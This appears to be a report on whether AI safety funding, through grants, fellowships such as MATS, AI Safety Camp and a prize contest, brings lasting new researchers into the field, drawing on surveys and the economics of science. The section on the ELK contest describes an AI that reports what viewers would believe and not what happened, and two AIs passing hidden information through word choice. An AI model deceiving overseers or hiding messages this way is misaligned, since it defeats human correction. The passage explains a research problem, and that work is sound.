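| MATS | 6 | 2% |

MATS was still young, so its low figure is a poor guide to its influence now. Most of the popular answers are ways of meeting people or encountering ideas. Philanthropists often paid for these things, but few respondents seem to have named a grant they had received. The 14 people who named Open Philanthropy may have meant its grants, its research or its staff.

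Personal grants may still matter more than the survey suggests. When people explain their careers, they may remember what first made them care about AI risk and forget what later allowed them to act on it. Hobbhahn mentioned both, but someone who joined a university group as a student in 2019 and left a job in 2022 because a grant helped them do so might name only the group.

Bergal also lists several reasons to distrust the percentages. The team found respondents unsystematically, partly through the organisations whose influence it wanted to measure. Respondents also knew who was asking, which may have made them think of programmes that Coefficient funded. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a third of respondents came through such organisations and 90 percent of them named a funded programme, compared with 45 percent of everyone else. The overall figure would then be 60 percent. A larger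 sample chosen in the same way wouldn't do much to correct this bias.

The survey also missed most people who tried the field and left, as well as those who heard the same arguments and were never interested, so an influence that many successful people mention may have had no effect on thousands of others. Even an important influence may only have brought a decision forward. Catherine Brewer, who works on AI governance grants at Coefficient, told Bergal that friends at Oxford perhaps made her take AI safety seriously six months earlier. She added that this led to a summer fellowship, so those six months might have mattered a lot, but no one can know how her career would have gone without them.

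The answers also mostly concern events from 2020 to 2022, when many people entered AI safety through effective altruism. Bergal thinks people now more often encounter AI safety directly. So although the survey is decent evidence that programmes can influence careers, it is weak evidence about how many people a new grant would bring in today.

### The boom and shortage around 2022

Money for AI safety became much easier to get in 2021 and 2022, and then suddenly much harder, mainly because of the FTX Future Fund. The fund gave away part of the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It spent quickly and had a low bar for funding projects. One observer in the field thought it led people to start more projects and encouraged even more people to join. Some of those projects probably shouldn't have received money. Others may have been good but had struggled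 before because their founders lacked the right connections or wrote poor applications.

FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. The fund never paid some of the grants it had promised, and some organisations were afraid to spend what they had already received in case a court made them give it back. Over the following months, other funders received far more applications than they could support. Open Philanthropy and LTFF both raised their bar for funding.

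The shortage was probably worst for newcomers. By one count, Open Philanthropy made 53 AI safety grants in 2022, worth over $70 million, while LTFF made 135, worth only about $5 million. The median grant was $239,000 at Open Philanthropy and $19,000 at LTFF. Individuals who could no longer turn to FTX therefore depended heavily on a fund with little money of its own.

This was a rough natural experiment. If grants were the main reason people enter the field, fewer should have entered after the money disappeared. There is no good annual count of entrants, but the field doesn't seem to have shrunk. McAleese's estimates of its size nearly triple between 2022 and 2025, although they may exaggerate the growth. At a 2023 conference in London, one attendee was stunned by how many skilled people were moving into interpretability from other fields.

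But OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy. Millions of people suddenly saw what AI could do, and newspapers and politicians began to take its dangers more seriously. The change in the number of people entering the field, ΔE, therefore depended on at least the change in money, ΔM, and the change in interest, ΔI:

ΔE = aΔM + bΔI.

Grant funding fell while interest in AI safety rose, and the number of new entrants shows only their combined effect. Suppose 120 more people entered the field in 2023 than in 2022. That increase could mean that ChatGPT attracted 200 people and the funding shortage kept 80 away, in which case money mattered a great deal, or that ChatGPT attracted 120 and the shortage kept nobody away.

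Timing also makes the comparison harder. Someone who heard about the generous grants of 2022 might have studied for a year before applying in 2023, when the money was gone. The surge in applications after FTX collapsed could therefore be partly a delayed effect of the boom. Some of those applications also came from established organisations that needed to replace FTX money, so the total isn't a count of newcomers.

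The collapse may also have discouraged people for reasons other than money. Bankman-Fried was closely associated with effective altruism, and some people may have wanted to distance themselves from the movement or the causes it supported. Others learned that a funder could fail to pay a promised grant, which gave them less reason to prepare for a future one.

Still, the period shows that interest can grow while grants are scarce, so funders can't assume that more people enter only because there is more money. It also suggests that money may be most useful when many people already want to work on AI safety but few funders can pay them, as in 2023. Those people were in a position closer to that of Ganguli's Soviet scientists than that of Myers's biologists. A modest grant might have kept someone in the field who was about to give up.

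The unpaid FTX grants could provide a better test than the overall growth of the field. Some people received their money before FTX failed in November 2022, while others had been promised grants but were still waiting. If the order of payment had little to do with how good or committed people were, a researcher could compare how many in each group were still working on AI safety several years later. Some of the unpaid group found replacement funding, so the comparison would tend to understate the effect of having no grant at all.

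## How much subsidised work would have happened anyway?

Counting every grant recipient who still works on AI safety five years later as a success can overstate what the grants achieved. Some recipients might have entered the field anyway, or another funder might have paid for their work. The gain is also smaller if they left useful jobs elsewhere, or if the extra money mainly raised salaries.

### Five kinds of displacement

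In the simplest case, the recipient would have entered the field without the grant. Some recipients would have lived on savings or done research in the evenings, and others would have arrived a year later, after finishing a degree. A grantmaker who looks for keen, well-prepared applicants will find many people like this, because those qualities also help people enter the field without a grant.

Researchers can also relabel what they already do. A computer scientist who studies how image classifiers fail on odd inputs can call this robustness research in one application and AI safety in the next. Governments face the same problem with tax credits for research. Romer (2001) reports in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?* that American tax authorities rejected 20 to 30 percent of the research spending that firms claimed each year. He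 thinks some of the rest may also have been relabelled ordinary spending.

If two funders like the same project, a grant from one may only save money for the other. Romer cites a study by Scott Wallsten of small American companies that won government research grants. The companies seemed to use the grants in place of other funds, with little or no net increase in research spending. Partly out of the same concern, Ryan Kidd gave PIBBSS, the programme for academics from other fields, only the minimum it had asked for. He writes in *Why I funded PIBBSS* that this would give other donors time to consider the project, and that his money would probably matter more to smaller, more speculative projects.

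A grant can also pull people out of other valuable work. If an engineer leaves an evaluations team to do independent research, the field gains that research but loses the engineer's work on evaluations. An AI safety funder is even less likely to notice the loss when a biologist gives up work on vaccines, because the loss is in another field.

Finally, more money may raise the price of research more than the amount of research done. If several funders compete for the same few people, they raise those people's pay without adding anyone to the field. This is hard to see in any single grant, since each one does pay for somebody's work.

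### A hundred grants of $80,000

Suppose a funder gives 100 people $80,000 each, or $8 million in total. Forty of them would have entered the field anyway, and another 15 leave other AI safety jobs to take the grants. The money brings in the remaining 45, of whom 20 stay, so the funder has paid $400,000 for each person it adds to the field who stays.

In general, the cost per lasting net entrant is

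g / ((1 − a − m) × s),

where g is the size of each grant, a is the share of recipients who would have entered anyway, m is the share who move from other safety jobs, and s is the share of the rest who stay. In the example, a is 40 percent, m is 15 percent and s is 44 percent.

If any one share is ten percentage points worse than assumed, the cost rises from $400,000 to about $515,000. But a funder is likely to misjudge some shares by much more than others, because it can find out where its grantees worked before and where they work now, but not what they would have done without the money. The table changes one share at a time, with a wider range for the one that is hardest to observe.

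| Share that changes | Favourable case | Cost per lasting net entrant | Unfavourable case | Cost per lasting net entrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would have entered anyway | 20% | $277,000 | 70% | $1,200,000 |
| Moved from other safety jobs | 5% | $327,000 | 25% | $514,000 |
| Stayed, among the rest | 60% | $296,000 | 30% | $593,000 |

The number who would have entered anyway matters most. If it were 80 out of 100, the money would bring in only five additional people, about two would stay, and the cost for each additional person who stayed would be $3.6 million.

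The numbers in the example are invented, but BlueDot Impact has made a comparable estimate for one of its courses. According to its *2022 AI alignment course impact*, 123 graduates of that year's course were later working roughly full-time on AI safety, including 18 who already were when the course began. BlueDot estimates that 20 of the other 105, or 19 percent, wouldn't be in the field without the course. In the example, 20 of the 60 newcomers who end up in the field, or a third, are there because of the grant, assuming that all 40 who would have come anyway also stay. The example may therefore be optimistic, though a course and a grant could easily have different effects.

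BlueDot says it also helped the other 85 people find good opportunities sooner. The figure of $400,000 gives no credit for this. Suppose the grants bring the 40 people who would have entered anyway into the field a year early, and the 25 who later leave each do a year of work first. That adds 65 years of work. If the 20 lasting entrants each stay for ten years, the grants lead to 265 extra years of work in total, at about $30,000 each. (Somebody still has to pay people's salaries after the grants run out.)

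Early arrivals matter more to a funder who expects dangerous AI soon. If only the next three years count, the total falls to 125 years of work at $64,000 each. The people who came a year early then account for about a third of the benefit, compared with 15 percent before. One defender of MATS similarly told critics that the programme mainly tries to get people into AI safety careers as fast as possible. But an early start isn't always worth a full year, because someone who would have spent that year in a good machine-learning group might have arrived better trained.

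### What rejected biologists did next

The best evidence on whether another funder would have paid comes from scientists who applied for money and didn't get it. Jacob and Lefgren studied successful and unsuccessful applications for standard NIH research grants from 1980 to 2000. Like Ganguli, they concentrated on applicants near the cut-off.

"The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity" found that a $1.7 million NIH grant led to one extra publication over five years. This was a 7 percent increase, which implies that a typical applicant would have published about 14 papers in that time without the grant. The paper suggests that scientists who lost an NIH grant found money elsewhere.

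NIH's $1.7 million may have paid for more than one paper. If a foundation supports a scientist whom NIH rejected, it has less to give to others. When NIH funds that scientist instead, the foundation can support another laboratory, whose papers are missing from the comparison between winners and losers. The study measures a grant's effect on the applicant, which can be much smaller than its effect on science.

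Grants made a larger proportional difference to junior researchers. A companion study, *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011), found that a fellowship also led to about one extra paper in five years, which for postdocs was a 20 percent increase. One explanation is that postdocs have fewer other sources of funding, which would also be true of many people applying for a first grant in AI safety.

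Publications don't show whether someone stays in the field. *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career in Federally Funded Biomedical Research* followed people who applied for NIH fellowships between 1996 and 2008. A fellowship raised the chance of later winning a standard NIH research grant, a sign of an independent career, by 4.6 to 6.1 percentage points, or about five additional independent researchers per hundred fellowships. The example above assumed 20 lasting net entrants per hundred grants, but remaining in a field is much easier than winning a major NIH grant.

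Economists can avoid some of these problems by studying a whole region or area of research. *The Economics of Science*, a set of lecture slides (Myers, 2023), describes several such studies. In one, Daniel Wilson examined research tax credits in American states. When a state made research 1 percent cheaper, firms did about 2.5 percent more of it there in the long run. But when other states made research cheaper, the first state lost research at about the same rate, which Wilson thought suggested "a zero-sum game among states".

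Another study, by Pierre Azoulay and three colleagues, found no such offset. They used quirks in the NIH's funding rules that gave some research areas a windfall. An extra $10 million in funding led to 2.3 more patents from private companies, and companies that patented more in one area didn't patent less in others.

Myers also describes his research with Lauren Lanahan on US Department of Energy grants to small firms. The firms that won grants produced only 26 percent of the extra patents that followed, so a study of those firms alone would have missed most of the benefit. Comparing people who got a grant with people who didn't can therefore make the grant look better or worse than it was.

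AI safety funders who compete for the same experienced researchers may cancel out each other's efforts, much like Wilson's states. This is less likely if they recruit from the rest of machine learning, because that field is much larger.

### When the money goes into salaries

Romer explains the effect on salaries with a simple equation. If people are the only thing research requires, then

E = N × w,

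where E is total spending, N is the number of researchers and w is their average wage. Suppose a field spends $100 million on 500 researchers at $200,000 each. Funders then raise spending by 10 percent. If nobody new can do the work, there are still 500 researchers, but each now earns $220,000. The funders have paid $10 million more for the same amount of research.

Usually, higher pay attracts at least a few people. Economists call the strength of this response the elasticity of supply, η (eta), which is the percentage increase in the number of workers when pay rises by 1 percent. For a small increase in spending, the share that goes into extra researchers is

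η / (1 + η).

If η is 0.5, only a third of the new money pays for more people. In the example, the field gets about 16 more researchers, and everyone's pay rises by nearly 7 percent. The share that pays for more people rises to two-thirds if η is 2.

In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) looked for this effect in American wage data. Most research spending goes on salaries, and he found that government spending raised them significantly. Between 1980 and 1984, a defence build-up increased federal research spending by 11 percent as a share of the economy. According to Romer, Goolsbee's estimates imply that this raised physicists' pay by 6.2 percent and aeronautical engineers' by 5 percent. *Rerouting the pork barrel* adds that civil, mining, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, didn't get the same rises, which makes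 a general boom in engineering a less likely explanation.

Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how well government research spending works may be 30 to 50 percent too high. Companies that received no government money also had to pay scientists more, so they could afford less research. Small AI safety organisations may have the same problem when a rich funder helps their competitors pay higher salaries.

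Romer thought the American government had spent 20 years subsidising the demand for scientists, by helping companies hire them, without asking where more scientists would come from. He wanted it to subsidise the supply instead. It could give universities training grants for increasing the proportion of undergraduates who take science and engineering degrees, and offer graduate students a new kind of fellowship.

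He also blamed universities for giving students too little information. His research assistant asked 60 leading graduate programmes in science and engineering for details, and none said how much their graduates earned. Seven out of ten business schools gave that information in their first reply. Higher pay can't attract students who don't know about it. AI safety funders could fix a similar problem cheaply by publishing what former grantees do and earn a few years later.

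In Romer's terms, a course or fellowship subsidises supply, while a grant for an established team to hire more people mostly subsidises demand. A personal grant to learn the field is closer to a supply subsidy. His argument therefore favours funding training and newcomers over giving established teams more money to compete for the same staff.

But the supply of researchers could be more elastic in AI safety than it was in physics in the 1980s, since many machine-learning engineers need little retraining. The supply of experienced mentors and research leaders is much harder to increase quickly, so extra money for them is more likely to go into higher pay. That may still preserve safety work by keeping people who would otherwise have left for AI companies, even though the number of researchers doesn't rise.

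### Safety research without safety funders

A 2026 count of machine-learning papers suggests that a lot of safety research now happens without support from specialist funders. It covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three of the main machine-learning conferences. A language model sorted the papers into four groups based on their titles and abstracts: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. It classed 2,328 papers as AI safety. Their share of accepted papers rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026, though the 2026 figure doesn't yet include NeurIPS.

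The researchers then searched the text of the safety papers for names from a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. They looked at the authors' affiliations and the acknowledgments, and had a language model check whether each match was a real connection or just a passing mention.

| Year | Safety papers with available text | Linked to a listed organisation or funder | No link found |
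|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 5 (56%) | 4 |
| 2026 | 954 | 150 (16%) | 804 |

Papers with a link increased thirtyfold, but papers without one increased two-hundredfold and account for about 85 percent of the growth. This would be surprising if most safety research depended on dedicated grants. Some of these authors probably have university posts, government grants or company salaries that let them choose safety topics, so support from a safety funder might change very little.

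The count doesn't prove this, though. It misses funders outside the list and credits deep in an appendix, so 16 percent is a minimum. It also misses earlier help. A professor may have learned about AI safety on a funded course, or a student may be developing an idea that someone else worked out with a grant. Research that would have been impossible without safety funders can therefore still be counted as having no link to them.

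Some of the growth may also be relabelling. A model given only titles and abstracts can detect when authors start to describe their work as safety, but not whether they have changed what they do. The boundary between safety and neighbouring subjects, such as explaining a model's decisions, is unclear. Interpretability is the largest category, with 657 papers, and adversarial robustness has 298. Both have long attracted researchers who weren't especially worried about dangerous AI.

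There were only nine papers on AI control and five on *model organisms*, which are AI systems that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study the problem. The count may miss some of this work because it leaves out reports, blog posts and workshop papers. There are now hundreds of safety papers, but ordinary academic growth won't necessarily cover every topic. Interpretability work is probably more likely to happen without a grant than work on a subject that university researchers rarely choose.

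### Why asking applicants isn't enough

The AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund asks for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding", according to the institute's *Grants* page. The fund offers universities and non-profits £50,000 to £200,000 per project. Applicants first send an expression of interest, and shortlisted applicants then develop a full proposal with a member of the institute's staff, usually over about two weeks.

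The institute can use those conversations to ask what applicants would do without the grant, but applicants have an incentive to say that the project wouldn't happen. The institute normally pays monthly, after recipients report on their milestones. This helps it check that the work takes place, but not whether the work needed the grant. Paying in arrears may also favour applicants who need the money less, because they must cover their costs until it arrives. The institute can pay in advance in exceptional cases.

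People have less reason to exaggerate once they have the money, but gratitude may still bias their answers, or they may not know what would have happened otherwise. *MATS alumni impact analysis* repeats the claim that Apollo wouldn't exist without MATS. A co-founder of Timaeus, another research organisation, began their answer about the programme's influence with "Very hard to say". The second answer may be more careful, but there is no good way to quantify it in a survey.

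Surveys also miss people who don't reply. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an audit of such programmes, calls MATS one of the most transparent but criticises its alumni survey. Only 46 percent responded, there was no comparison group, and MATS combined people who thought it had "possibly" made a difference with those who thought it "probably" had. Suppose half the respondents said the programme changed their career, and every respondent judged this correctly. The share among all alumni could still be anywhere from 23 to 77 percent. MATS warns that a later survey attracted mostly engaged and successful alumni, and that their views on the programme's influence aren't a controlled estimate.

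The audit emphasises that 30 percent of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and suggests that people this motivated would probably have found their way into alignment research anyway. That may be true, but the survey answer doesn't show it, because someone willing to do MATS unpaid might still have depended heavily on its mentors and colleagues to succeed. The answer is better evidence about the stipend, and it suggests that many of the other alumni did need to be paid something.

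BlueDot's method is more convincing because it compared what people said in 2024 with the career plans they had described in 2022, before they knew how things would turn out. A funder could do the same by asking every applicant about their plans and checking later. Many people who intend to enter AI safety never do, so BlueDot may have undercounted the people it helped if it assumed that everyone with such a plan would have carried it out.

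### Following the people who missed out

*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* has a dataset of more than 600 people who completed fellowships, which could show how many still work on AI safety after one, two or three years. But it offers no method for finding the share who would have entered the field anyway, which it calls the "Golden Egg". A list of fellows alone can't show this, because it includes nobody who was refused a place.

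MATS is now well placed to compare people who narrowly won a place with people who narrowly missed one. About 2,200 people entered the selection for roughly 120 places in summer 2026, and MATS reviewed applications centrally for the first time, instead of having each research stream review them separately. If it kept the scores, it could identify those who narrowly missed out and see where they are working in 2029.

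A lottery would be better still, because reviewers may prefer one borderline applicant to another for good reasons that don't appear in the scores. The funder would accept the clearly strong applicants, reject the clearly weak ones and draw lots among the rest. It would lose little, since it can't confidently rank that middle group anyway.

Suppose the 100 recipients in the earlier example had won such a lottery and another 100 similar people had lost. A few years later, 75 winners would be working on AI safety: the 40 who would have entered anyway, the 15 who came from other safety jobs and the 20 whom the money brought in permanently. Among the losers, 55 would be working on AI safety. The difference of 20 is the number of lasting net entrants, which the funder could calculate without asking anyone about their motives.

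Chance would make the real result less exact. With 100 people in each group, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points either way, so the funder would know only that each lasting net entrant cost between $240,000 and $1.1 million. With 400 in each group, the range would narrow to $300,000–$600,000. LTFF made only about 90 grants a year, and many weren't borderline, so small funders would have to combine their results.

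The comparison would also show how many losers found another funder. It couldn't show what that funder would otherwise have supported, a limitation it would share with Jacob and Lefgren's study. Detecting relabelling would require comparing people's work before and after the lottery. An increase in salaries across the field would affect winners and losers alike, so comparing them wouldn't reveal it.

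Losing may also discourage people. If a rejected applicant gives up on AI safety because they conclude they aren't good enough, the gap between winners and losers grows, but the grants haven't brought in anyone extra. The funder could reduce this effect by telling borderline applicants that a draw decided the result.

The results would apply only to borderline applicants. The strongest applicants may be more likely to enter the field without a grant, because other funders and employers also want them, or less likely, because they have better offers elsewhere. A funder could see within a year whether winners were more likely to start, but would need several years to learn whether they stayed.

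## What speculative grants and new entrants have produced

No AI safety funder seems to have published the results of such a lottery. Most evidence on speculative grants and training programmes comes from looking up what grantees and trainees did afterwards.

### Grading the Long-Term Future Fund

*2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) graded the grants that the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made in November 2018 and April 2019. New managers had recently taken over the fund and begun to make more speculative grants, and some commenters had harshly criticised their choices. In the April round, the fund paid $875,150 to 21 recipients. The managers had reopened applications for two weeks after an unexpected donation of about $715,000 (Long-Term Future Fund, *April 2019*, 2019).

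By the time Sempere looked, the recipients had all had at least two years to produce something. He quickly searched for each one on Google and two online forums, then judged whether the project had gone better or worse than expected. He rarely contacted anyone, because that would have taken much more work.

| Sempere's grade | Grants | Money | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 | $30,000 |
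| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 | $29,000 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 | $27,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 | $37,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | $48,000 |

He left out five other grants, worth $195,000, because of a possible conflict of interest.

Eleven of the 23 projects did at least as well as expected. That is 48 percent of the grants and 41 percent of the money, slightly better than Sempere's summary of a 30 to 40 percent success rate. If all six of the unknown projects went well, the share of grants would rise to 74 percent. Those six were the largest grants on average and received over a third of the money. Sempere was at first inclined to treat silence as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some of these grants, he learned that the recipients had done work and either hadn't published it or had put it somewhere hard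 to find.

Sempere found the success rate intuitively disappointing, but thought it might mean that the fund was taking the right amount of risk. The rate alone can't settle that. Karnofsky was prepared to see nine out of ten long shots fail as long as the tenth was big enough, and a fund where half the projects succeed looks rather cautious by that standard, but Sempere was grading projects against expectations. Someone who promised a series of articles and wrote them would do well even if the articles changed nothing. His grades are therefore decent evidence that many recipients did what they had said they would do, but much weaker evidence about whether the fund found anything of great value.

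Sempere also noticed that people who had already done the kind of work they applied for seemed to do significantly better. He suggests that people try something for free, show they can do it, and get paid later. This approach is good for the funder's success rate but bad for newcomers who can't afford to work for free, whose careers a small grant is most likely to change.

### Two grants he described

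Sempere published his reasoning for only two grants. One was $39,000 for Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. When LTFF made the grant, his videos averaged about 20,000 views. The nine he made over the next two years averaged 107,000, or nearly a million in total. Assuming Miles received a similar grant every year, Sempere estimated the cost at about 7 cents per view. Viewers' donations and probably advertising also supported the channel, so the grant wasn't solely responsible for the views, but Sempere thought even 30 cents per view would be cheap. He graded the grant as more successful than expected.

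Miles already had a channel and an audience, so this grant went to someone with a track record. The effect of the views is also unclear. Sempere thought the important question was whether the videos led to new researchers, new donors or some wider change in society, but he had no way to measure that. If one viewer in 100,000 became a researcher because of the videos, the grants produced nine or ten researchers and were a bargain. If nobody did, the value of the grants depends on what a better-informed public is worth.

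The other grant was $50,000 for Vyacheslav Matyuhin, who ran Kocherga, a Moscow centre for people interested in effective altruism and clear thinking. Matyuhin told Sempere that the money had kept Kocherga running until 2020, after which it covered its own costs. It had since moved online and was holding 8 to 12 events a week, with 100 to 120 registrations. Sempere rated the grant as successful as expected. But the grant produced little evidence about whether Kocherga was worth funding, since he wrote that the case for its impact seemed much the same as three years earlier.

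The three projects that Sempere graded as unsuccessful remain anonymous. He shared his notes with some of the fund's managers, a few of whom found them at least somewhat useful, but he did not publish them. He thought that most of the grantees had taken a reasonable risk and that a bad review from a stranger might hurt them, especially if it was wrong. This is considerate, but it means that other funders can't learn from the $110,000 in unsuccessful grants, although they can study Miles's success in detail.

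### A contest on a problem nobody could solve

A failed long shot is easier to examine when the organisation that tried it reports on it. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which then had two researchers, offered prizes for ideas about getting an AI system to report honestly what it knows, a problem called *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK).

Suppose an AI system guards a diamond by predicting what a camera will show. A thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI may have worked out that the diamond is gone, but people watching the video see nothing wrong. Developers reward the AI for answers that seem right to people, so it could learn to report either what really happened or what a person watching the video would believe. The two strategies give different answers only when something has fooled the people, who then can't correct the AI.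 Entrants had to propose a training method that would make the AI report what really happened.

Each entrant in the contest described a training method, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) tried to think of a situation in which it would fail. According to ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a method could win $5,000 if it survived every counterexample ARC had already published, even if ARC then found a new one. ARC offered up to $50,000 for a very promising idea it hadn't considered. It also paid four people a total of $11,000 for proposals they had made before the contest, a small example of retroactive funding.

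ARC was looking for new ideas and people to hire. A major purpose was also to help newcomers understand the problem well enough to contribute, so it encouraged "dumb questions", offered feedback on rough outlines and rewarded good ideas it had already thought of.

In the first round of its ELK contest, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) assessed 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 to eight of them, according to *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. ARC's *ELK prize results* gives the final total as 197 proposals. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, but nobody won $50,000. The awards came to $274,000, nearly eight times the average grant that Sempere graded.

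For example, Sam Marks, who won $20,000 in the first round, proposed penalising an AI whose answers change a lot when the world has changed only a little. If the thief tries repeatedly and puts the screen up faster each time, the camera might just catch it going up on the ninth attempt and miss it on the tenth. An honest AI would describe these two attempts in almost the same way, since the diamond disappears in both, but an AI that reports what people would believe would suddenly change its answer. ARC's counterexample was that the AI may not store similar situations in similar ways. If it represents the world in sentences, adding the word "not" is a tiny change with a huge effect on the meaning, so even honest answers would change sharply.

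Sixteen of the individuals and teams that ARC credits proposed versions of one other idea, which was to reward the AI if its answers were useful to a second AI. ARC's first objection to all of them was that the two systems could pass hidden information through the choice of words. Patched versions faced a harder form of the same problem, in which the first AI hides its message in details that people can't check. These proposals tended to fail together, like the projects with a shared assumption described earlier. ARC admitted that it had underestimated how much the entries would overlap.

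The number and quality of the entries surprised ARC, and several entries contained something new to it. But the contest did not solve the problem, because ARC could still describe a way to defeat each of the main approaches.

The contest may have done more for people's careers. Marks was a doctoral student in mathematics at the time and later joined Anthropic, where he worked on AI safety. Jacob Hilton, another first-round winner, later became the head of ARC. But Hilton was already an AI researcher at OpenAI, and other winners, such as Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind, had worked on AI safety for years. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many winners were new to the field or how many stayed. Besides the prize money, the contest took up entrants' time. If the average proposal took a week, they put in nearly four years of work in total, and most received nothing for it.

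### What an outside assessment of AI Safety Camp found

AI Safety Camp, which began in 2018, puts newcomers into small research teams for a few weeks or months. The teams work online and part-time, so people can join without leaving their jobs. The organisers paid the consultancy Arb Research $10,000 to assess what the camp had achieved. In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, Holton and Yagudin (2024) concluded that the camp had produced new researchers for roughly $12,000 to $30,000 each.

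Their team looked up 101 attendees from three of the camps. Not counting camp projects and their follow-ups, 21 had published something on AI or AI safety since the camp and nothing before it. The assessors then excluded people who already had research experience in AI or a related field, since they might well have moved into safety anyway. That left eight people, or 7.9 percent of the 101.

Only 24 of 249 participants replied to a survey, and four of those said the camp had been pivotal in getting them into alignment research. The results vary greatly depending on how the assessors treated the people who didn't reply. The table shows what each way of counting implies if the camp takes 100 people a year, for the lowest and highest budgets the organisers had proposed.

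| Way of counting new researchers | Share of participants | Cost each at $60,000 a year | Cost each at $300,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First publication came after the camp | 20.8% | $2,900 | $14,000 |
| Same, without earlier research experience | 7.9% | $7,600 | $38,000 |
| Called the camp pivotal, among those who replied | 16.7% | $3,600 | $18,000 |
| Same, if nobody who ignored the survey would agree | 1.6% | $37,000 | $187,000 |

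Holton and Yagudin settled on a range of 5 to 10 percent, in which they were only 70 percent confident. That gives $6,000 to $60,000 per researcher, with $12,000 to $30,000 in the middle. With only eight people, sampling error alone leaves a plausible range of about 4 to 15 percent for the true share.

The count of eight also depends on who was excluded. It would miss someone with research experience in a neighbouring field who moved into safety only because of the camp, and it would include a beginner who was already determined to work on AI safety. Holton and Yagudin acknowledge that the camp attracts people who are already interested.

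They had no comparison group of similar people who didn't attend, and instead compared the camp's costs with those of LTFF's grants for learning new skills. Those grants came to about $53,000 for a year, so even if every grant had created a researcher, the camp would have been about as cheap or cheaper per researcher. Assuming perfect results favors LTFF, but the comparison also makes the camp look cheaper than it was by leaving out participants' unpaid time and the cost of training them afterwards. One former participant wrote that he went from the camp to MATS and then lived on funding for independent research, so a full account would divide the credit for his career among all three.

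Ryan Kidd of MATS objected to another of the assessors' comparisons, between creating a new researcher for about $40,000 and supporting an existing one for about $80,000 a year. He wrote that a funder can't support existing researchers unless new ones are created first, and that a lack of training and mentoring usually limits the supply of researchers more than a lack of money does. Holton agreed that programmes at different stages complement each other.

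Even at a low cost per researcher, grants may produce less work than they seem to. In a discussion below the assessment, Holton assumed that each new researcher would do ten years of useful work, which at $30,000 each gives 333 years per million dollars. A reader pointed out that a model of other training programmes discounts work by 20 percent for each year of delay and gives research engineers much less credit than scientists. At that discount, ten years of work count as about 4.5. Holton also assumed that half of the recruits would become engineers and ignored their work, which lowered his figure to about 75 years. If people take three years to get started, the figure halves again.

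None of these figures measures the quality of the research, which the assessors thought was too difficult to judge. They considered Fabien Roger, who had gone on to Redwood Research, typical of the eight, and thought Alex Mallen, then at the research group EleutherAI, had achieved the most. Holton had expected to find hardly anyone whose career the camp had really changed, but found several clear cases.

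Arb's directors had attended the camp, though Holton carried out the investigation independently. Even so, the assessment is better evidence than most programmes offer. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* examined 17 programmes and found that none had published a comparison group. Only two had published the response rate of the survey behind their claims, and only AI Safety Camp had paid for an outside assessment and published it in full. Kidd replied that the camp probably did this because it was struggling to raise money, while better-funded programmes had little reason to. The camp's organisers did use Arb's preliminary figures in an appeal to donors, warning that the programme would probably end without more funding. Coefficient Giving has reviewed MATS in detail several times, according to Kidd, but hasn't made the reviews public.

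### What MATS alumni report

MATS has trained over 500 researchers since late 2021. In 2026 it reported that about 80 percent of its alumni work directly on AI safety or security and about 10 percent have co-founded an organisation or research team. Its alumni and current fellows have contributed to more than 160 papers, which other researchers have cited over 7,800 times. This is a lot for a programme less than five years old, although mentors share the credit for much of it.

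*MATS alumni impact analysis* reports that in 2024, 78 percent of the 72 alumni who replied to its survey were working on alignment, 49 percent in a job or internship and 29 percent as independent researchers. Independent researchers may depend on the next grant, and one alumnus wrote that working on short-term grants had proved too stressful. If none of the alumni who didn't reply worked on alignment, the share among all alumni would be about 36 percent.

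Of those who replied, 68 percent had published alignment research, most often as a post on the forum LessWrong. 78 percent told MATS that their publication possibly or probably wouldn't have happened without the programme, and 10 percent said the programme had brought it forward by more than six months.

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies, 106 of which it broke down by cohort. Of those 106 people, about 68 had published something since the programme, and about 35 had a paper at a leading conference. People from recent cohorts had published less, as expected after only a few months. The employment figures are less useful because they conflict. The breakdown puts between 83 and 100 percent of each cohort at AI safety organisations, while the accompanying summary gives 50 to 80 percent or more. The breakdown also lists every respondent in one cohort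 as working at both a safety organisation and a frontier AI company.

Respondents to the 2025 survey also said how MATS had helped. They mentioned better research or technical skills most often (32 mentions), but many also mentioned a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). A better CV or reference can help an employer notice a good candidate they would have overlooked, but it may also just help that candidate get a job that someone equally good would have got.

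| Result | Who supplied it | Estimate of what would have happened otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp: 8 of 101 changed course | Outside assessors, from public records | The assessors' judgement, without a comparison group |
| MATS 2024: 78% of respondents work on alignment | Alumni | None |
| MATS 2024: 78% might not have published otherwise | Alumni | The alumni's own opinion |
| MATS 2025: about 68 of 106 had published | Alumni | None |
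| MATS 2026: about 80% of alumni work on safety | MATS | None |

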